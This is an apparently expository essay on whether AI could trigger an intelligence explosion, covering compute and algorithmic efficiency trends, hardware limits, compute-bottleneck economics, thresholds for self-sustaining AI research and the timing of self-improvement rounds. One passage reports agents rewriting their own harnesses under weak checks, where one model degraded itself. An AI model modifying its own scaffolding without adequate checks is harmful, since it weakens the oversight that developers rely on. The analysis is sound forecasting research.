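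Later data show that software still had a lot of room to improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three to six each year. If those rates held from April 2023, when Cannell wrote, to December 2026, software became roughly 50 to 700 times as efficient.

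*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how badly they predict text after the first stage of training, has fallen over time. More computing could explain part of this, but his colleague Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, often far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Cannell put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at perhaps 10²⁵ operations. On that estimate, these Claude models used less than ten times as much computing as GPT-4, though they are far more capable. If Anthropic had followed the long-run trend for the largest training runs, about fourfold growth a year, they would have used more than a hundred times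 as much.

*My picture of the present in AI* reaches a compatible conclusion, attributing perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data.

Prices have fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has dropped about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Competition and better chips also lower prices, so these figures overstate the gains from software alone.

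These figures count against Cannell's suggestion that neural networks were already about as good as AI would get, at least if he meant the whole method of training and running them. They fit better with his prediction that nobody would suddenly find a vastly better design. Even at sixfold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, and Genewein and colleagues credit most of the gains to many small changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index of AI capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration began roughly when models that reason step by step arrived, and it is far short of a thousandfold gain in a week.

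However, these steady gains don't refute the claim that AI could improve suddenly. Good and Bostrom expected an explosion once machines did most of the work of improving machines, and people have led most of the research behind these figures. The record is mainly evidence against the idea that a single undiscovered insight could make AI a million times as efficient. As Cannell argued, such an insight becomes less likely with each year that many talented people look for it and find only smaller ones. But the record also shows that better programs can substitute for a great many chips, so AI systems that took over the research might still have plenty to improve.

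### Whether chips have stopped improving

A more recent argument from hardware aims at superintelligence itself, as well as at a fast route to it. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let models run on cheaper hardware. In Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything a human can, which for Dettmers includes physical work.)

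His argument begins with memory. A processor has to fetch data from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and smaller transistors have improved arithmetic much faster than fetching. A processor's larger memories are slower than its smallest one, even when all of them use the same technology, because the data have further to travel. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, 10,000 times Cannell's figure, but couldn't supply it with data fast enough for the chip to be useful.

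Dettmers says graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and number formats of 16, 8 and then 4 bits. He expected the gains from connecting chips more efficiently within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

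This matters because he thinks that each equal step in AI performance takes exponentially more resources. Improving chips used to offset the growing expense, but companies now have to pay for it themselves, so he expected scaling to last one more year, or perhaps two. He doubted that superintelligence could help, because he thought that it couldn't speed up the development and manufacture of new memory, and that the transformer, the standard design for language models, was already close to the physical optimum.

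Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models answering users' requests often use less than 10 per cent. Cannell's sums assume full use, so a realistic version would divide the daily totals by about five. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 lagged behind the available hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and had yet to make much use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest ones.

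The unused capacity Fu described is real but limited. Raising hardware use from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would make training five times as fast, and developers could do that only once. He expected better software and 4-bit training to deliver about another order of magnitude. The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* and largely agreed that AI's effects depend on how widely and how well people use it. Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write the specialised programs that run on AI chips. AI can therefore help developers use the spare capacity he described.

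Evidence from 2026 supports Fu's view of AI progress. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch's capability index. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above an earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had just changed how it calculates the index, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable. But Kaplan's curves show loss falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above Fable 5.2.

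The evidence on chips is more mixed. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work. This supports Fu's claim that the hardware could do more, and also Dettmers's point that raw arithmetic is a poor measure of a chip.

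Broadcom's average chip also became about 20 per cent more powerful in one quarter, as the total computing power it shipped doubled while the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent. This doesn't refute Dettmers, whose claim was about performance per dollar. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, but that trend covers six decades and could hide a recent slowdown.

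Dettmers's deadline for scaling, the end of 2027, hasn't passed yet. His larger mistake was probably to expect AI progress to stall along with scaling, since companies greatly improved their models in 2026 without especially large training runs. He partly anticipated this when he warned AI companies that their data centres could lose much of their value if research proved more important than scale.

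The memory problem may still limit much larger models. As a model grows, developers have to split its calculations into smaller pieces across more chips, and eventually the chips spend too much time moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines this problem for training runs beyond 10²⁸ operations, more than a hundred times the size of most of the runs that trained the 2026 Claude models.

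### Frictions and the forces against them

Genewein and colleagues consider hardware limits alongside other obstacles. They first estimate how fast effective compute is growing by multiplying three yearly growth rates.

1.5 (better chips) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. They then discuss frictions that could slow AI progress and why each might not stop it.

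| Friction | What Genewein and colleagues set against it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of high-quality training data | AI systems can generate new data by acting in simulations and in the real world |
| Investors stop increasing their spending | Better chips and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year |
| Each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more computing | Effective compute has itself grown exponentially, so ability could still rise steadily |
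| More advanced models need much more computing to run | Today's abilities would probably still become cheap and widely available |

The answer about investment is the most useful here because it doesn't require AI to keep getting more capable. If costs fall fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Dettmers would dispute the part of this fall that comes from better chips. If chips stopped improving but algorithms continued to cut costs threefold a year, the same work would cost about $17,000 after ten years.

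Genewein and colleagues think current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, and they expect any explosive growth to level off eventually, although nobody knows when. They also point out that even a superintelligence might be unable to rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. But their figures show that a fast change need not depend much on new physics. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will increase a millionfold in six years, on conventional chips and without AI taking over the research.

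## Whether limited compute would stop AI from speeding up AI research

People led most of the research that made AI software much more efficient between 2023 and 2026. If AI systems took over that research, better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the extra researchers could find still better algorithms. In a software-only intelligence explosion, this loop keeps speeding up while the stock of chips stays fixed.

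*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, describes what he considers the best objection to such an explosion. The objection is that researchers can't use reasoning alone to tell whether a new training method works. They have to train a model with it, which takes chips. A company with a million AI researchers might quickly come up with a million ideas, but the researchers would have to share the same chips to test them. Careful design gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a point, and as the easy ideas run out, the remaining ones take more experiments to find.

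Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The other 90 per cent went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly shape a released model.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

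d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ × *R*^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers can reach the same performance with half the training compute, *A* has doubled. Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, so by this measure *A* rose about 700-fold. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output.

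The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If it is below 1, a team of constant size achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has needed more and more research effort.

AI could supply that effort. Suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(φ + λ − 1), so progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1. If λ is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent when φ is 0.2 and lowers it by about 29 per cent when φ is −0.5.

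Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, concluded from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. But this calculation counts only labour as research effort and leaves out delays from limited access to chips.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

To include the queue, economists use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one number describes how well each input can replace the other:

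*R* = [α × *K*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is labour, human and artificial. The weight α sets how much each input matters. Davidson weights them equally, so α is 0.5. If today's compute and labour are both set to 1, *R* is also 1, and later values of *R* give the speed of research as a multiple of today's.

When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements and neither is much use without the other. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term is left:

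greatest possible speed-up = 0.5^(1/ρ)

For a ρ of −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32.

| ρ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

At a ρ of −0.5, even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers would need three months to do what now takes a year. At −0.2 they would need about 11 days. They couldn't sustain either pace, because research effort could not grow any further while ideas kept getting harder to find.

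Epoch AI used this formula to argue that an explosion would soon hit a bottleneck. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps the speed-up at about sixfold. Davidson found that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about twofold and about a hundredfold.

### Objections to the ceiling

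These estimates come from work very different from AI research. Economists typically measured them where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. These are guesses from a small sample, but a washing machine factory would be unlikely to gain as much from the same improvement in its staff.

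Davidson also points out that economists' estimates of ρ are closer to zero over longer periods. One explanation is that a sudden influx of workers is wasted until managers reorganise the work to make use of them. That might take a human industry decades, but AI researchers who think very fast might do it in weeks.

With equal weights, the formula also gives the same limit whether staff or chips are fixed. If ρ is −0.4, a company that kept its present staff and got unlimited chips could never go more than about six times as fast. Applied to a laboratory whose only computer was an abacus, the formula would imply that even unlimited modern computers could make its research only about six times as fast, which is absurd.

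A defender can fairly reply that compute would obviously be the scarce input in that laboratory, so nobody would give the inputs equal weights. But the history of AI raises a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which comes to at least a millionfold in a decade. Staff numbers at the leading companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year. If researchers and chips were as hard to substitute for each other as the manufacturing estimates suggest, extra chips should by now be nearly worthless without many more people to use them, but AI companies still want as many as they can get.

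Perhaps the most important objection is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever ρ is. The ceiling disappears, and the outcome again depends on whether φ + λ is greater than 1.

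A sceptic can answer that only large experiments are informative, for example ones that use 1 per cent as much compute as the biggest training run. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these, because they improve the biggest models just as much as the experiments. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. However, the leading companies have also bought far more chips and may each have kept up their own supply of large experiments, which weakens this last point.

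Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because he and the AI researchers he talked to can think of so many ways to save compute, such as stopping failing experiments early or choosing better ones. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion in which effective compute for training grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. He also argues that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until AI has multiplied research labour by more than a thousand. Either value would give a dramatic speed-up at that point, but he seems to understate the difference a little, since a thousand times the labour already speeds research up 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0.

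### Opposite answers from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 and provide 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

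They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is another way of expressing ρ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that there is no ceiling. If it is below 1, there is one. To estimate σ, they looked at what companies did when wages rose relative to the price of compute:

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Their first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to computing prices. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

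For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they took to be proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments doesn't speed up research.

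The same history can produce both results because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages while frontier models have become much bigger. If the input is compute, companies seem to have switched to it as it got cheaper. But the price of a single frontier-sized experiment has risen faster than wages, so if the input is frontier-sized experiments, companies kept paying for them as they got more expensive, as though they couldn't do without them.

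The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. They admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it used closer to nine times as much compute for research as for training. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the result much if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

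The first estimate isn't secure either. In one check that calculated computing prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line. With equal weights, this would imply a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, which is too high to prevent much. Still, the estimate isn't convincing by itself, because whether it implies a ceiling depends on how computing prices are calculated.

The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Even if researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, the number of useful experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run stays the same as models grow, unless that fraction shrinks. To speed up research without more chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

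### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They ask how strong the whole loop is at the moment. Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

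"Self-sustaining" here means that AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

The paper measures capability in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Across many models, a tenfold increase in effective compute goes with a gain of about 15 points, so one point takes about 17 per cent more effective compute, or about 0.15 in the natural logarithms the paper uses.

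The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. This means a given percentage increase in efficiency takes an equal percentage increase in inputs.

The threshold follows from these two numbers. Suppose researchers improve their algorithms enough to gain one point. The next point will be harder to find, so gaining it just as quickly will take about 15 per cent more research effort. If the new model makes research 15 per cent more productive, progress continues at the same pace. If the increase is larger, progress speeds up, and if it is smaller, progress slows unless the company hires people or buys chips.

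Cunningham and colleagues get a rough idea of the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Estimates from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 for a report on Claude Mythos Preview said AI made them about four times as productive.

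4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is a gain of 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over this period. But they think the gain per point is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The gain per point for the latest models could therefore be higher than the average over all 16 points.

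### How easily the figures move

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The survey also asked about people's own work, but research has other inputs, such as chips for experiments, and making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple the number of chips.

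The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates for leading models run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. With research inputs still tripling each year, the same test gives these results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
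| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of only 9 per cent would be enough. The threshold would be higher if research inputs were growing faster, and there is some sign that they are. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own programming had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably still below the threshold, mainly because the survey figure is very likely to be inflated, but it could be within a factor of two of it.

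Points on the index are also an unreliable measure of AI research ability. The index averages many kinds of tests, so a model can gain a point without getting better at AI research, and even a large improvement in research ability may not raise its score by a point.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long explosion. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, the total cost falls only by half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a program run faster. Some of these improvements have low limits. For example, once a company is using the full capacity of its chips, it has no spare capacity left to gain.

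METR has some evidence of this from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that more AI labour of the same quality soon runs out of improvements to find.

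There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms work best on very large models. If that is true of future improvements, a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent methods and be unable to use them. But researchers may have found methods for large models because their companies were building large models. AI systems limited to fixed hardware might look for and find a different kind of improvement.

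In practice, the amount of hardware will grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, it could still add to the growth this spending is already driving. This slower route would depend on factories and power stations, so physical limits on those would matter much more.

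### Why a share of the work isn't a speed-up

Anthropic published figures about its own research in the autumn of 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code contributions per engineer averaged more than 45 times their 2024 level. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI research and development at the company. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and put the share at under 1 per cent in February.

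Anthropic thinks its research has sped up much less than its output of code. Its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. If research had sped up as much as the output of code, Anthropic would be doing a year's work in about eight days.

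Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code, and Claude takes over nine-tenths of that and does it instantly. The engineer saves 36 per cent of the week and gets through the work about 1.6 times as fast. Other steps then take up a larger share of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by mid-2026.

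AI also changes what code people write. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog that a company where AI writes 90 per cent of the code may be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. An engineer who would once have written a 50-line script might now ask for a 2,000-line tool with charts. This raises both Claude's share of the code and the amount of code per engineer, but it doesn't make the experiment the code is for finish any sooner.

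The 26 per cent figure is closer to what matters, since leading a piece of research involves more than typing. But if Claude did that 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads a lot of minor projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

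Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work wouldn't directly show how much faster AI progresses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the overall pace of progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed one was fourfold.

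These guesses imply very different values of ρ in the formula for labour and compute. With equal weights, doubling the pace of research takes about 4.5 times as much labour if ρ is −0.2, about 6 times as much if it is −0.5, and 40 times as much only if it is very close to −1. At −1, even unlimited labour can do no more than double the pace. If Anthropic is right, limited compute is already a severe constraint. Redwood Research is sceptical, and its own guess fits a much milder constraint.

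Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its share prospectus that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models rather than current ones. This is a company's forecast about its own products, but the company also has the best data.

### The data that would settle it

Outsiders have very little evidence about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Even the companies may learn of a sharp acceleration late. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its measurements arrive with a delay, so it might recognise one only after it had happened.

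Companies could easily publish some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also want to know how research budgets are split between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There are no public data on how much is spent running AI researchers. With these figures, the 15 per cent threshold would be based on measurements instead of trends from before AI agents were very useful.

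Measuring the gain per point would take an experiment. A company could randomly assign researchers to use an older or newer model for several weeks and compare how much they achieve. It would have to judge their results rather than count lines of code, and the trial would be more informative if it covered whole projects, including time spent waiting for chips.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that more analysis of the existing data won't help much, because the data are less reliable than most people in the debate realise. A direct test of the bottleneck would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, but cheaper with AI ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,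 twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers brought almost as much progress as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. If it brought almost none, the sceptics would be right about today's research, though not necessarily about research that AI had reorganised.

None of this would show whether AI can learn from ever smaller experiments, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Companies may already have the records to find out. For each major improvement since about 2020, they could compare the size of the experiments that led to it with the size of the model that first used it. If the experiments have been shrinking relative to the models, chips are less of a limit than the total number of large experiments suggests.

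## How long one round of self-improvement takes

An AI that discovers a better training method doesn't become more capable until someone has trained a model with it, and that takes time however strong the feedback is. Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the "generation time", a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that models of an intelligence explosion usually neglect generation time, and that this makes infinite growth look much easier than it is.

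### Smooth growth and growth in rounds

These models typically use a smooth equation, d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, where *A* measures the ability or efficiency of AI. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1. If *r* is even slightly above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modelled computers that produce the knowledge needed to make computers faster. His curve could look like an ordinary exponential for a while before it went vertical. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that merely setting *r* to 2 produced a singularity.

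If *r* is 2, *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). *A* reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it grows without limit as time approaches 1.

The smooth equation assumes that every tiny gain feeds back at once. In practice, developers have to finish an improved system before it can help with the next one. Suppose each round adds the square of the current ability:

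next *A* = *A* + *A*²

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

If each round takes three months, these five rounds take 15 months. *A* never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If the smooth equation's unit of time is three months, it reaches infinity at the same moment that the system that improves in rounds has doubled.

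The numbers depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, and there is no agreed unit. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. On a natural-log scale, the five rounds above go from 0 to 15 instead of from 1 to 3 million. Changing the scale in this way can make growth look faster or slower than exponential, but it can't create or remove a singularity.

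### Rounds that get shorter

Infinite growth becomes possible again if the rounds keep shrinking. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rounds shorten so quickly that even infinitely many of them take a finite total time.
- The gains from the rounds add up without bound.

If rounds of self-improvement shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time eventually exceeds any limit. If the rounds instead take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months.

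Whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, as an extreme comparison from Ord shows. In the first of two loops, which has no singularity, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, which has one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The first loop would be far more alarming to live through. Starting from 1, *A* passes 2,000 in the third round and 10⁶⁰⁰ in the fourth. The second loop takes about 100 units of time to reach infinity, and after half that time *A* has gained only about 70.

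### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ord takes his main example of rounds getting shorter from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on the faster computers do the research behind the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year.

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

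In a simplified version of the model that Solomonoff (1985) proposed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, speed would be infinite after four years. In his own version, computing costs initially halved every four years. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, enough AI to match the whole community of computer scientists, the model reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51.

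Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He still thought the research community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to humanity receiving relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds, of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, stay the same, and every later round takes three months.

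| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The minimum time per round turns the explosion into exponential growth, but speed now increases 16-fold every year. If speed had kept doubling every two years, it would have grown only eightfold by the end of year six.

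Ord thinks a similar course is plausible for AI. Progress would speed up while AI research shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

### Loops that take hours

How short a round can be depends on what the AI is improving. In the fastest loop, the AI leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the harness, or scaffold, which is the program that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. Ord says such a loop could take seconds, but testing makes it much longer.

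In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), four models rewrote their own harnesses, starting from 49 lines of code. In each round, a model attempted 60 tasks, read the records of its attempts and edited the code. Five rounds usually took 9 to 14 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent only about half an hour in total on its five editing sessions, and running the tasks took most of the rest. A model that edited instantly would therefore finish only slightly sooner. On new tasks of the same kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points out of 100 and then scored about the same as it did in a harness built by professional engineers.

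Shortening the checks could make the rounds faster, but it can also let harmful changes through. Xu's set-up accepted any new version that ran, without comparing its scores with the old one's. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted part of its record of each task, misread the resulting confusion as useless repetition, and kept deleting more. It finished 9 points below where it had started.

Fine-tuning takes hours or days. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, said in March 2026 that it trains a model on interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours. AI agents can also fine-tune models themselves. In one case in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent trained four successive versions of a model in four hours, raising the model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.10 to 0.65. An agent in *PostTrainBench* (2026) took 9 hours and 20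 minutes to raise a small model's score on a programming test from 0 to 37 per cent, after its first training attempt ran out of time.

The four agents in *Athanor* (2026) worked for 104 hours and cost about $12,000. They raised a small model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version its developer had released. The clearest limit on their work was the lack of variety in their ideas. The agents trained a separate, smaller model rather than improving themselves, and that model didn't then take over the research, so the 104 hours cover only one step of a self-improvement loop.

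### Loops that take months or years

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model from scratch takes about three months and that frontier releases are one to two years apart. Anthropic released several models in 2026 alone, so the estimated gap between releases now looks too long, although not every release requires training from scratch. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments come before the final training run, so a full round takes longer than that run.

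Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, whereas a singularity requires runs to get shorter. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms.

Developers could reverse this trend. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought estimates that the need to shorten training runs would delay the acceleration of AI progress only slightly. Without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double about six times, because one doubling would be used to shorten the runs.

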